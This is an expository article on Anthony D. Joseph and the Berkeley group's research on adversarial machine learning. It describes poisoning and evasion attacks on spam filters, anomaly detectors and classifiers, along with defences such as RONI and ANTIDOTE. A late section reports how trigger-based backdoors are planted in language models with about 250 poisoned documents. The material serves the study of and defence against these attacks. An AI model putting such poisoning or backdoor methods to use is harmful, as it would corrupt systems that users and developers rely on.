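# Anthony D. Joseph on attacks against machine learning, and his place in the field's history

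## Joseph, the Berkeley group and their description of the attacker

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learning systems and defenses against them. The attacker may be a spammer trying to get an advertisement past a mail filter, or an intruder trying to make a network monitor raise so many false alarms that its owner switches it off. Anthony D. Joseph, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, began publishing on the subject in 2006 with his colleague J. D. Tygar and a changing group of students and collaborators, including Marco Barreno, Blaine Nelson and Benjamin Rubinstein. The Berkeley group held that designers cannot tell whether a learning system is secure until they write down what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The group wrote that description, used it to plan attacks on working systems, and then looked for training methods that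 would withstand those attacks.

### Joseph and the record of his views

Joseph finished his doctorate at MIT in 1998 and joined the Berkeley faculty the same year, according to *Anthony Joseph*, a profile from CITRIS, a University of California research institute. He is a Chancellor's Professor in the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences and formerly directed Intel's research laboratory in Berkeley. The Open Technology Fund, which funds work against internet censorship, lists his main interest as systems and networking, not machine learning. MIT lists secure machine learning alongside genomics, data centres and mobile computing.

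Joseph is usually a faculty author on the papers, listed some way down. *Joseph, Anthony D*, his page in the ML Anthology index of machine learning publications, has four entries, and he is first author of none of them. His name comes first on the 2019 book *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, but its four authors are listed alphabetically.

Joseph's views on secure learning are available only in texts he co-authored: the papers, the book, and a manifesto from a 2012 workshop at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. The closest to a text of his own is a 2006 workshop paper, written with Nelson alone, about how much effort it takes to attack a very simple learner. A survey by Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, expanded an invited talk that Tygar, not Joseph, had given. These texts don't separate Joseph's opinions from those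 of his co-authors, so the positions in them belong to the authors jointly.

### Training a learner, and what an adversary breaks

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, worked from one running example, a network intrusion detector. Traditionally an expert wrote the detector's rules by hand, and the rules often missed new kinds of intrusion. A learner builds the detector from examples instead. Each example is a point x, a unit of network behaviour, with a label y that marks it as normal or as an intrusion. From some family F of candidate functions (linear functions, say, or neural networks) the learner picks the one with the smallest total error on the training examples:

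f* = the f in F that minimises Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is a loss function, which is zero when the prediction f(xᵢ) matches the label yᵢ and usually positive when it does not.

The sum includes only examples the learner already has, but the detector's owner cares about traffic that has not arrived yet. Learning from those examples relies on an assumption called stationarity, which is that future points will come from the same distribution as the training points. If that holds, a function that did well in training should do about as well in use.

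Ordinary traffic departs from the assumption because habits and software change. An adversary's traffic can depart from it much more, because the adversary chooses the change. An attacker who can add points to the training set can make f differ from what honest data would have produced, and one who cannot influence training can still look for inputs that f gets wrong and send only those. A detector that is right about 99 in 100 ordinary points may therefore be wrong about every point an intruder sends.

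Many detectors retrain continuously to follow slow drift in the data. This loosens the stationarity assumption but also gives an attacker repeated chances to steer the updates. Barreno and colleagues warned that such gradual attacks may be hard to detect. Four years later, in *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) wrote that analyzing and strengthening learners when the stationarity assumption fails is "the crux of the secure learning problem".

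### Earlier work on learning with an opponent

The Berkeley group cited their predecessors at length. The earliest theoretical work they knew of was a 1993 article by Michael Kearns and Ming Li, which studied an adversary with full control over a fraction β of the training examples. Such an adversary can generally prevent a learner from keeping its error rate below ε once β reaches ε/(1 + ε). For a target error rate of 5%, the adversary needs to control slightly less than 5% of the data.

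The practical cases came from spam filtering. At a conference in 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming described training a second spam filter on the responses of the filter under attack, then using it to find words that would get spam past the first. In the same year, Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game in which each feature the spammer alters has a cost, and the filter is adjusted in advance for the spammer's best disguise. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues pointed out that this defence is weak because it assumes the attacker plays optimally against the original filter. If the attacker changes nothing, the new filter misclassifies some messages that the original classified correctly. In 2005, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek asked how many queries an attacker needs to find the lowest-cost input that a classifier will let through. They found that,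 for linear classifiers and under some restrictions on the attacker's costs, polynomially many queries in the size of the problem are enough.

Each of these works dealt with one kind of attack. Kearns and Li considered only attackers who tamper with training, and Lowd and Meek considered only attackers who don't. The Berkeley authors said that nobody had yet given a comprehensive view, which seems fair judging by the works they cite.

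### The three axes

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues defined an attack as targeting the learner that is supposed to guard a computer system, as distinct from an intrusion, which targets the system itself. They then classified attacks by influence, security violation and specificity.

Influence is whether the attacker can affect training. A causative attack alters the training process through the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training unchanged and works on the finished model, for instance by probing it. The security violation is the kind of damage. An integrity attack gets harmful items classified as normal, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable. Specificity is a continuum from targeted attacks, which aim at one point or a small set, to indiscriminate attacks, for which any error of the right kind is enough.

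The choices are independent, which gives eight classes. The examples in the table follow the hypothetical spam attacks that Barreno and colleagues described in 2010.

| Class | Targeted example | Indiscriminate example | Usual name now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causative integrity | Send harmless messages built from the words of one planned advertisement, so that the retrained filter passes it | The same, where any of many variants of the advertisement will serve | Poisoning (targeted poisoning or a general integrity attack) |
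| Causative availability | Send spam containing the likely words of one legitimate message, so that the filter blocks that message | Send spam full of ordinary vocabulary, so that the filter blocks normal mail in general | Poisoning (availability poisoning in the indiscriminate case) |
| Exploratory integrity | Reword or obfuscate one chosen spam until it passes | Try changes on several campaigns and use whichever gets through | Evasion; adversarial examples |
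| Exploratory availability | Forge one person's address as the sender of a spam campaign, so that bounces and angry replies bury the inbox | The same against any of several inboxes in an organisation | Denial of service |

The Berkeley group illustrated the causative integrity attack with a toy example. A spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at individual words cannot tell the two apart, so if it learns that the harmless message is acceptable, it lets the advertisement in. The spammer has to make sure that the filter retrains before the campaign starts, and the trick works less well for words such as "Viagra" that are already strong signs of spam.

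The Berkeley group were themselves using the word "poisoning" by 2011. Battista Biggio, an Italian researcher who published on poisoning in 2012 and on evasion in 2013, regards the adversarial examples that others then demonstrated against deep networks as an independent rediscovery of the same gradient-based idea. The old and new terms do not match exactly. In 2006 the Berkeley group described exploratory attacks mainly as attempts to discover information about the learner. By 2010 they had shifted the emphasis to exploiting mistakes the trained classifier already makes, which is much closer to what people now call evasion.

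Exploratory availability is the weakest part of the scheme. In the forged-sender example, the filter need not make any mistake, since the replies that flood the inbox are not spam. The authors admitted that attacks of this class on learning components were uncommon, and suspected that an attacker who wants to cause a denial of service without access to training has better options. They suggested two attacks that involve the learner more directly. One is to fake intrusions that seem to come from an innocent host, so that an intrusion-prevention system blocks that host. The other is to send many emails with images, so that slow image analysis delays the mail.

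The group was interested in causative attacks, which it considered "unique to machine learning systems and potentially more harmful". Spammers were already rewording messages to get past filters, and the literature had covered that in detail. The group's experiments on a spam filter and a detector of abnormal network traffic both involved corrupted training data.

### The game between defender and attacker

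A taxonomy sorts attacks but does not say how one unfolds. For that the group described learning as a game. In the version that Huang and colleagues gave in 2011 it goes as follows:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm H.
2. The attacker, who may know H, chooses a procedure A(train) for corrupting the training data and a procedure A(eval) for corrupting the data that the system will meet later.
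3. The defender runs H on the corrupted training data and obtains a classifier f.
4. The classifier labels the corrupted later data, and a comparison with the true labels settles how well each side has done.

In the game, the influence axis determines which moves the attacker can make. An exploratory attack has no A(train), so the attacker affects only the later data. The security violation and specificity axes determine which outcomes are costly. In the 2010 version, Barreno and colleagues scored the game by summing a cost C(x, f(x), y) over the later points. An integrity attack puts high costs on harmful items that get through, and an availability attack puts them on harmless items that the system blocks. In a targeted attack, only a few points carry a high cost. For simplicity, they mostly assumed that whatever hurts the defender helps the attacker equally, and said that their arguments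 did not depend on this.

The defender commits first, and A(eval) may depend on the training data and on f itself, so the attacker can respond to the classifier in use. In the game of Dalvi and colleagues, the defender moved last. Barreno and colleagues chose an order that is harder for the defender but probably more realistic for a deployed filter, which spammers can test against for as long as it stays unchanged. They also allowed for a repeated game, in which both sides see everything that happened in earlier rounds and try to minimize their total cost.

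### Privacy as a third kind of damage

In 2006 Barreno and colleagues mentioned in passing that a classifier's decision boundary, the border between what it accepts and what it rejects, might reveal confidential information about the training set. Huang and colleagues later made this a separate category, the privacy violation, in which the attacker uses the learner's responses to infer something secret about the people whose data it was trained on. For example, a spam filter's treatment of certain keywords may reveal what its users write about and to whom. Researchers now study such attacks under names like membership inference and training-data extraction.

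For a measure of protection the 2011 authors turned to differential privacy, a definition due to the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. Let M be a randomised procedure that publishes some result computed from a database. M is ε-differentially private if, for every two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one row and every possible result t,

log( Pr[M(D₁) = t] / Pr[M(D₂) = t] ) ≤ ε

When ε is small, changing one person's record hardly alters the probability of any result. Huang and colleagues applied the definition to a very strong attacker who knows every row except the last and has unlimited computing power. This attacker simulates M for each possible value of the missing row and looks for the simulation that best matches the real responses. If ε is small enough and the attacker makes few queries relative to the size of the database, the simulations differ by less than the sampling error,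 and the attack fails with high probability. The same holds if the attacker can rewrite the known rows. The protection comes from added noise, which makes the responses less accurate.

### What the attacker knows and can change

The game does not specify how much the attacker knows. Huang and colleagues divided this into knowledge of the learning algorithm, the features it uses and the data. They used Kerckhoffs' principle, from an 1883 work on military cryptography, as a guide. Under this principle, a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy, because that security is lost once the secret is revealed.

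The Berkeley group assumed that an attacker knows the learning algorithm, as cryptographers assume that an attacker knows the cipher. According to the 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues, an attacker who does not know what type of boundary the learner draws may need a number of probes proportional to the size of the whole input space, while one who knows the algorithm may need only a few well-chosen probes.

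It is harder to judge whether an attacker knows the features. A designer with few deployments may be able to keep them secret, but many tasks use standard features, such as the individual words of a document, and an attacker can often approximate the rest. Secrecy is most plausible for the data, since organisations tend to protect user data anyway, but even then an outsider usually knows something about it. A spammer, for example, knows which messages he sent to the filter and usually knows what language the victim reads.

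Huang and colleagues offered two models of the attacker's capability. In the insertion model, the attacker can add only a limited number of data points but has full control over their contents. This suits spam, where the sender fully controls each message but can supply only a fraction of the mail that a filter trains on. The natural measure of an attack is then the number of messages it takes. In the alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the data points, but only to a limited degree. This suits a monitor that records traffic volumes in successive time slots, because the attacker cannot create a time slot and shares each existing one with everyone else on the network. The measure of an attack is then the total size of the change.

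Other limits on the attacker depend on the application. An email's sender writes the body but cannot control the information that mail relays add on the way. Attackers can usually produce only the malicious class of data. The group thought it was hard to trick people into marking spam as legitimate, but easier to get them to mark a strange-looking message as spam. Their work on spam filters therefore leaned towards availability attacks, in which every attack message enters training with the label "spam".

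### Why write the attacker down, and how strong to make one

In computer security, a threat model is a profile of the attackers, their motives and their capabilities. Barreno and colleagues defended its use in machine learning by arguing that evaluating any system's security means repeatedly identifying the classes of attack, testing the system against them and strengthening it. Testing against one particular attack is a poor substitute, and in 2006 Barreno and colleagues had already predicted that it would lead to an arms race in which adversaries devise attacks that the evaluation did not represent.

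Perhaps the better argument for describing the attacker is that designers must weigh protection against accuracy. Joseph and his coauthors observed in 2010 that changes that protect a learner in the worst case generally make it less effective on average. A designer who has not specified which attacker the system faces cannot decide whether the protection is worth the lost accuracy.

In 2010 the group followed their field's custom of overestimating the attacker's strength when in doubt. A year later Huang and colleagues warned that a model that assumes an omnipotent adversary without good reason may be "overly pessimistic". Such an adversary knows the algorithm, the features and all the data, and can therefore reconstruct the classifier exactly and design the best possible attack on it.

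The group had run into the problem in their first paper. Barreno and colleagues analysed a simple detector that accepts any point within a fixed radius of the average of its training data and retrains on whatever it accepts. They gave the attacker complete control, so that every training point was an attack point. The resulting bound is nearly worthless when the attacker needs to move the average only a short distance, because a single attack point shifts it by a full radius when there is no honest data to hold it in place. If the detector starts with N honest points, the attacker needs at least N(e^D − 1) points to shift the average by D radii. With 1,000 honest points, the attacker needs about 650 points to shift it by half a radius and about 1,700 to shift it by a full radius. Barreno and colleagues attributed the weakness of the earlier bound to their assumption of complete control.

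Huang and colleagues varied the attacker's knowledge and measured how much each piece of it helped. In their traffic study, for instance, they compared an attacker who adds traffic blindly with one who can see a single network link and one who can see the whole network, including future traffic. They knew the last attacker was impossible but included it to find the limits of the attack.

Describing the attacker still requires judgements about the people involved, and these can go out of date. The assumption that users would not deliberately mislabel their own mail was reasonable for a filter serving one person or a small office. Huang and colleagues noted that it fails for web-based mail services, where many account holders may be malicious.

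## Poisoned training data and training that resists it

The Berkeley group first analysed poisoning on the fixed-radius detector from their 2006 paper. The detector retrains on whatever it accepts, so an attacker who wants it to accept a particular intrusion can drag the sphere of accepted points towards that intrusion, a little in each round. Barreno and colleagues worked out how many attack points this takes. The group returned to the example repeatedly, and Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) used it in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* to open the part of their book on poisoning.

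### Dragging a detector towards a target

In every round, the attacker does best to place points where the line from the centre to the target leaves the sphere. The detector would reject points further out, and points closer in would move the centre less. If the new points raise the training set's total from M₁ to M₂, the centre moves by 1 − M₁/M₂ of a radius. The points stay in the training set, so a later batch of the same size moves the centre less. Sending every point in the first round is inefficient, because the centre moves by at most one radius however many points arrive.

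The cheapest plan multiplies the total by the same factor in each round. For a shift of D radii over T rounds of retraining, the number of attack points M must satisfy

M ≥ ((T − 1)/(T − D))^(T − 1)

An attacker needs far fewer points if the attack is spread over more rounds. For D = 3 and four rounds, the bound is 27 points, and the attacker can meet it exactly by adding 1, 2, 6 and then 18 points. The first point moves the centre a full radius, and each later batch moves it two thirds of a radius. With ten rounds the bound falls to about 9.6, and with unlimited rounds it approaches e², or about 7.4. Because the attacker can only add whole points, adding one per round takes 11 points.

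Clean starting data greatly increases the number of points an attacker needs, because each attack point then moves the centre by only one radius divided by the current total number of points. For a detector that starts with N clean points, the bound for a shift of D radii is N(e^D − 1), so an attacker facing 1,000 clean points needs about 6,389 points to shift the centre by two radii.

The model still simplifies a lot by assuming that no honest traffic arrives during the attack, that the attacker knows the detector's exact state, and that the detector never discards old data. Huang and colleagues pointed out that keeping old data is why long shifts take the attacker so much effort, but that it also makes the detector steadily worse at following honest changes. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov studied more realistic versions, including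 attackers who control only part of the traffic. They found that poisoning works well against an unconstrained detector but that a defender can make it arbitrarily difficult under the right constraints.

### Poisoning a spam filter

In 2008 the group turned to software that people were using. SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads, gives each word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail, or "ham") and 1 (typical of spam). Before some smoothing, the score of a word w is

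P(w) = s / (s + h)

Here s is the share of training spam that contains w, and h is the share of training ham that does. The filter combines the scores of up to 150 of the most telling words into a message score. By default, it labels the message ham if that score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked a spam filter with spam full of ordinary vocabulary. The user correctly labels these messages as spam, and the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, called ham, and a surname appears in one ham message and no spam. Training on 101 attack messages that contain the surname raises its spam score from 0 to 0.99. If those messages also contain a common word, previously found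 in 2,000 messages of each kind, its score rises only from 0.50 to 0.51. Huang and colleagues later explained that the attack works because the next message will probably contain several rare words, even though any particular one is unlikely to appear.

The experiments used training sets of 2,000 and 10,000 messages from a public collection based on Enron's email. For the dictionary attack, Nelson and colleagues tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet newsgroups. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the larger training set, it made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, enough that most users would stop using the filter.

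Joseph and his co-authors acknowledged that the 1% figure understates how much text the attacker must supply, because the attack messages are enormous. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so the attacker supplied more than 85% of the text.

The focused attack aims to block one message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid is likely to use, such as the names of the rival company and its employees. Nelson and colleagues tested this on 20 target messages, using an inbox of 5,000 messages and adding 300 attack messages (6% of the inbox, although the paper prints 16%). An attacker who guessed 30% of a target's words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time.

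### Defending the filter

Barreno and colleagues had suggested regularization as a defence in 2006. The learner minimises

Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λJ(f)

where J penalises complicated functions and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A larger λ makes the learner rely more on the designer's prior expectations and less on the data, so poisoned points have less pull. Unfortunately, so do honest ones. The authors called their ideas about defences speculative and did not test them. The spam study can serve as a partial test, because SpamBayes already smooths each word's score towards a prior value, which Barreno and colleagues described in 2010 as a form of regularization. The dictionary attack worked anyway. Smoothing has most effect on words that the filter has rarely seen, and a hundred attack messages overwhelm it.

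The group's own defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests what each message does to the filter before letting it into the training set. The 2010 version worked as follows:

1. Start with an inbox of about 1,000 messages and set aside 50 of them for calibration.
2. From the rest, draw three pairs of sets, each with 100 messages for training and 100 labelled messages as a quiz.
3. Train the filter on each training set with and without the new message, and compare its accuracy on the quiz.
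4. Do the same for the calibration messages, to see how much an ordinary message changes the result.
5. Reject the new message if its average effect on either ham or spam accuracy is more than three standard deviations below the calibration median.

RONI rejected every dictionary-attack message. It did much worse against focused attacks, catching 7% of the attack messages when the attacker knew a tenth of the target's words and 25% when the attacker knew all of them. This is probably because a message designed to block one future email barely worsens the filter's classification of a hundred unrelated quiz messages. The table shows how much legitimate mail the filter still classified as ham in the 2010 tests, when attack messages made up 1% of the training set. For focused attacks, the figures cover only the targeted messages.

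| Attack | Classified as ham without RONI | Classified as ham with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 95% |
| Usenet word list | 47% | 95% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Focused, 30% of words known | 30% | 36% |
| Focused, 50% of words known | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused, all words known | 0% | 21% |

RONI also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. It threw out about 3% of non-attack messages, and the filter's accuracy on ham fell from 98% to 95%. (The 2010 paper also gives the starting figure as 97%, probably because of rounding.) Its accuracy on spam rose from 80% to 87%, which suggests that training on some non-attack messages makes the filter less accurate. Training took about a hundred times longer with RONI. The authors also worried that RONI might reject a new type of spam that a user had labelled correctly, which would slow down learning. RONI also needs a starting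 inbox that the attacker has not poisoned.

Nelson and colleagues also tried resetting the filter's two thresholds to fit the training data, since a dictionary attack raises the scores of both ham and spam. This stopped the filter from classifying ham as spam, but it then classified almost all spam as unsure. When a member of the SpamBayes mailing list suggested implementing RONI, Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he was already doing something like it intuitively when he trained his filter by hand.

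### Poisoning a traffic monitor

The attacks on the spam filter made it block legitimate mail. In the group's other large experiment, the attacker poisoned a network monitor's training data so that it would miss a later denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a victim.

Other researchers had designed the monitor for the backbone of an internet provider. It records the traffic on every link in five-minute slots. On Abilene, the American research network in the study, this gives 54 numbers per slot. Links tend to get busy together, so a few patterns account for most of the variation. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these patterns, which are the directions in which the data vary most. The monitor treats the top four patterns as normal traffic and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic falls outside them.

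*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) describes an attack that exploits this reliance on variance. The attacker chooses a route for the flood and sends extra traffic, or "chaff", along it during the monitor's training week. PCA then learns that traffic on this route normally varies a lot, so the monitor is less likely to notice the flood.

After training on clean data, the monitor missed 3.67% of simulated floods. An attacker who could see only one link, and who added chaff when that link was already busy, raised the miss rate to 28% by increasing average traffic on the affected links by 10%. The hypothetical attacker who sees the whole network and its future traffic raised it to 38% with the same increase. Evading detection about 90% of the time required 30% more traffic, which an operator would probably notice.

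A slower attack, which the group called Boiling Frog poisoning, is harder to spot. The monitor retrains every week and discards whatever the previous week's version flagged, so the attacker starts with a little chaff and increases the amount each week. Each version of the monitor then accepts slightly more than the one before, much like dragging the sphere. In an early version of the experiment, three weeks of 5% growth gave the attacker an even chance of evading detection. Rubinstein and colleagues ran their multi-week tests on synthetic traffic because the real six-month record drifted too much for the monitor to work consistently, even without an attacker. They argued that steady synthetic traffic should be easy for the monitor, so its failure there is strong evidence against it.

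### Replacing the variance

ANTIDOTE, the group's defence, does not try to decide which data are poisoned. It keeps the design of the monitor but replaces variance with a measure of spread that a few extreme values cannot move far, the median absolute deviation:

MAD = 1.486 × median of |rᵢ − median(r)|

Changing the last of the values 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 to 100 raises the standard deviation from about 1.6 to about 40 but leaves the median absolute deviation (MAD) unchanged.

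ANTIDOTE first centres the data on a type of median instead of the mean. It then looks for the direction in which the data have the largest median absolute deviation (MAD). There is no efficient exact method for this, so it tries a grid of angles and searches more finely around the best one. It then removes that direction from the data and repeats the search for the next. Finally, it sets a new alarm threshold. The original threshold was derived for leftover traffic that follows a normal distribution, but the real leftover traffic had more extreme values. ANTIDOTE therefore uses the median and the MAD to fit a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails.

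The two monitors performed about equally well on clean data, so ANTIDOTE, unlike RONI, loses almost no accuracy when there is no attack. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010), a doctoral thesis whose committee Joseph chaired, reports that with 10% chaff, the original monitor's balance between missed floods and false alarms became much worse while ANTIDOTE's barely changed. But the chaff in these experiments was designed to inflate variance, which ANTIDOTE does not use. The group's rule was to assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, and an attacker who knew about ANTIDOTE would presumably design chaff to shift the MAD instead.

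### Computing the poison, and backdoors

The group had found each of these attacks by studying one learner and looking for its weak assumption. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov showed how to compute poisoned training points. Nelson had moved to the University of Tübingen by then, and the paper built on the Berkeley taxonomy and experiments. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that has the widest possible margin. Small changes to a training point usually move this boundary smoothly, so an attacker can calculate which changes would do the most harm.

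The attacker copies a training point and gives the copy the wrong label. The attacker then calculates which change to the copy would increase errors on a separate set of examples, makes a small change in that direction, updates the classifier, and repeats until the errors stop rising. Biggio and colleagues tried this on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they illustrated, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the training data and chooses the poisoned point's label. They considered the control over labels an important practical limitation because in spam filtering, for example, users supply the labels.

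An attack that raises the error rate this much is fairly easy to notice. In 2017 Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg described a stealthier kind in *BadNets*. They trained a neural network that read road signs normally but mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it. Researchers call this a backdoor, and the sticker is its trigger. Like the focused attack on SpamBayes, a backdoor does damage only on inputs that the defender is unlikely to test. RONI would probably miss it for the same reason, unless the quiz included the trigger.

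### Poisoned language models

Language models train on huge amounts of text from the web, where almost anyone can publish. In October 2025 Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions reported how much poisoned text it takes to plant a backdoor, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text.

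This result counts against measuring an attack by its share of the data, as Kearns and Li's theorem and the graphs in the SpamBayes study did. In the sphere model, doubling the clean data doubles the number of attack points needed, but extra clean data hardly helped against these backdoors. For attackers who insert data, Huang and colleagues proposed counting the messages, and this other measure from the Berkeley group has lasted better. The group's explanation of why rare words made SpamBayes vulnerable may also apply here. If a trigger almost never appears in honest text, more honest text provides no evidence against what the attacker has taught the model about it.

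The proportion of training data that is poisoned may still matter for other kinds of poisoning, where clean data directly conflicts with the poisoned data. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and a model with 13 billion parameters is small by current standards, so the result may not apply to subtler backdoors in the largest models.

The group assumed that a spammer can rarely get a message labeled "ham" into the training data. This assumption does not hold for language models. A language model learns to predict the next word, so the text acts as its own label. Whoever writes a document chooses both the prompt and the response that the model learns from it.

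RONI's central idea, that poisoned data will measurably reduce accuracy, also looks doubtful. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Daniel Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation. The poisoned models were more likely to repeat medical errors, but they did as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks. Retraining a large language model to test each document would also take far too much computation. Alber and colleagues instead checked the models' answers against a database of medical knowledge, which caught about 92% of the harmful content but did not change the poisoned model.

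## Inputs altered to fool a trained model

The Berkeley group's main contribution on evasion was a theory of how many attempts an attacker needs to get an input past a trained model.

### Searching for the cheapest change

Lowd and Meek had posed the problem for linear classifiers. Suppose a filter blocks the message x* that a spammer most wants to send. Each unit of change to feature d costs the spammer c_d, so a different message x costs

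A(x) = Σ c_d |x_d − x*_d|

The spammer can submit test messages, perhaps through a dummy account with the same email provider, but sees only whether each one passes. The spammer wants a message that passes and whose cost is at most 1 + ε times the minimum cost of any passing message. Lowd and Meek first reconstructed the filter's boundary and then worked out which message to send. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010), which Joseph co-authored, showed that the spammer can find such a message without reconstructing the boundary.

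Their results cover convex-inducing classifiers, which split the possible inputs into two sets, at least one of them convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The fixed-radius detector is an example, because the points it accepts form a solid sphere. Linear filters also qualify, since both sides of a flat boundary are convex.

If the blocked set is convex and there are D features, the search goes as follows:

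1. Start with a low cost at which the filter blocks everything and a high cost at which something passes.
2. Pick a cost C between them and submit 2D test inputs, each of which spends all of C on raising or lowering one feature.
3. If the filter blocks all of them, convexity guarantees that it blocks everything else costing C or less, so C becomes the new low cost.
4. If one passes, keep it and make C the new high cost.
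5. Stop when the high cost is at most 1 + ε times the low one.

With 1,000 features, starting costs of 1 and 1,024, and a tolerance of 10%, this takes seven rounds and at most 14,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee success with fewer queries than there are features.

The search is harder when only the accepted set is convex, as with the sphere, because the least-altered accepted point may lie between the test inputs. The group adapted a method that takes random walks inside the accepted region and repeatedly cuts away parts that cannot contain a less-altered point. The number of queries grows roughly as D⁵. This is polynomial, and therefore efficient by the theory's standard, but 1,000 features would require roughly 10¹⁵ queries.

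Mapping the whole boundary of a convex set can take exponentially many queries. An attacker needs only one good point, so a classifier that is hard to copy may still be easy to evade.

The results depend heavily on how the attacker measures cost. If cost is straight-line distance and the blocked set is convex, the attacker needs at least

((1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1))^((D − 2)/2)

queries in the worst case. For an image with 784 pixels, getting within a factor of two of the smallest possible change would take more than 10⁴⁸ queries. This sounds reassuring for the defender, but it applies only to attackers who learn nothing except yes or no and who insist on a guarantee.

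### What real attackers can and cannot do

Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the features and can query any point in feature space. But a spammer has to send actual emails, and it may be hard or impossible to write one that produces a particular combination of features. The filter's responses may also be noisy or partly hidden, and the filter may adapt while the spammer is querying it. The queries are conspicuous because each is a variation on the message the spammer wants to send.

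Huang and colleagues added that even polynomially many queries can be too many. A filter may use hundreds of thousands of words as features, so a spammer might need to succeed with far fewer queries than features, which the theory rules out even for linear classifiers. But real spammers only need a message whose cost is low enough, not a near-optimal one. Huang and colleagues therefore suggested asking how much an attacker can reduce the cost with a fixed number of queries, which seems the more useful question for someone running a filter.

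As defences, they suggested randomising the classifier, or spotting suspicious queries and answering them misleadingly. But they acknowledged that "no proven defense against evasion has thus far been proposed".

### Following the gradient

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used information beyond a yes-or-no answer. Nelson was again a co-author, and the paper refers readers to the Berkeley group for a full taxonomy of attacks.

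Many classifiers compute a score g(x) and label an input malicious if the score is above zero. Starting from a malicious input x⁰, the attacker solves

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d measures the size of the change and d_max is the most the attacker can afford. The gradient of g gives the direction in which the score changes fastest. The attacker takes a small step that lowers the score, moves the input back within the limit if it has gone too far, and repeats. In the Berkeley version, the attacker minimised the cost of getting past the filter at all. Biggio and colleagues instead fixed the budget and pushed the score as low as possible, because a defender can stop an input that barely passes by adjusting the threshold slightly.

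They considered an attacker who knows the trained classifier exactly and another who knows only its type and the features it uses. The second attacker collects some examples, labels them by querying the target, trains a substitute classifier on them, and uses the substitute's gradient to decide how to alter an input.

The main test targeted detectors that identify malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Removing content from a PDF tends to break it, so the attacker could only add keywords. Adding five to ten was almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine. Attackers who trained a substitute detector on 100 files did nearly as well as those with full knowledge of the real one.

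Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade because their scores were almost flat across large regions, so the gradient gave the attacker no direction to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the attack towards known legitimate files, evasion worked much better. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, two of Biggio's co-authors, had supposed in work on their own PDF detector that nonlinear detectors would resist evasion. They later used the gradient attack to show that these were vulnerable too. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, Biggio and Fabio Roli concluded that a system's resistance to an attack designed for some other system is not meaningful evidence of its worst-case security.

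### Changes too small to see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reached a similar optimisation problem while studying what deep networks learn. They weren't trying to protect a filter. Given an image x and a wrong label t, they looked for a small change r that minimises

c‖r‖ + loss(f(x + r), t)

while keeping every pixel within its valid range. The constant c sets how much the size of the change matters. This attacker knows the whole network and uses its gradients. For almost any image that a network classified correctly, Szegedy and colleagues could find a change that made it fail, and on photographs the change was often invisible to people.

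They also found that an image altered to fool one network often fooled others with a different architecture, or with the same architecture but different training data. An attacker could therefore prepare an attack on one network and use it on another without querying the second.

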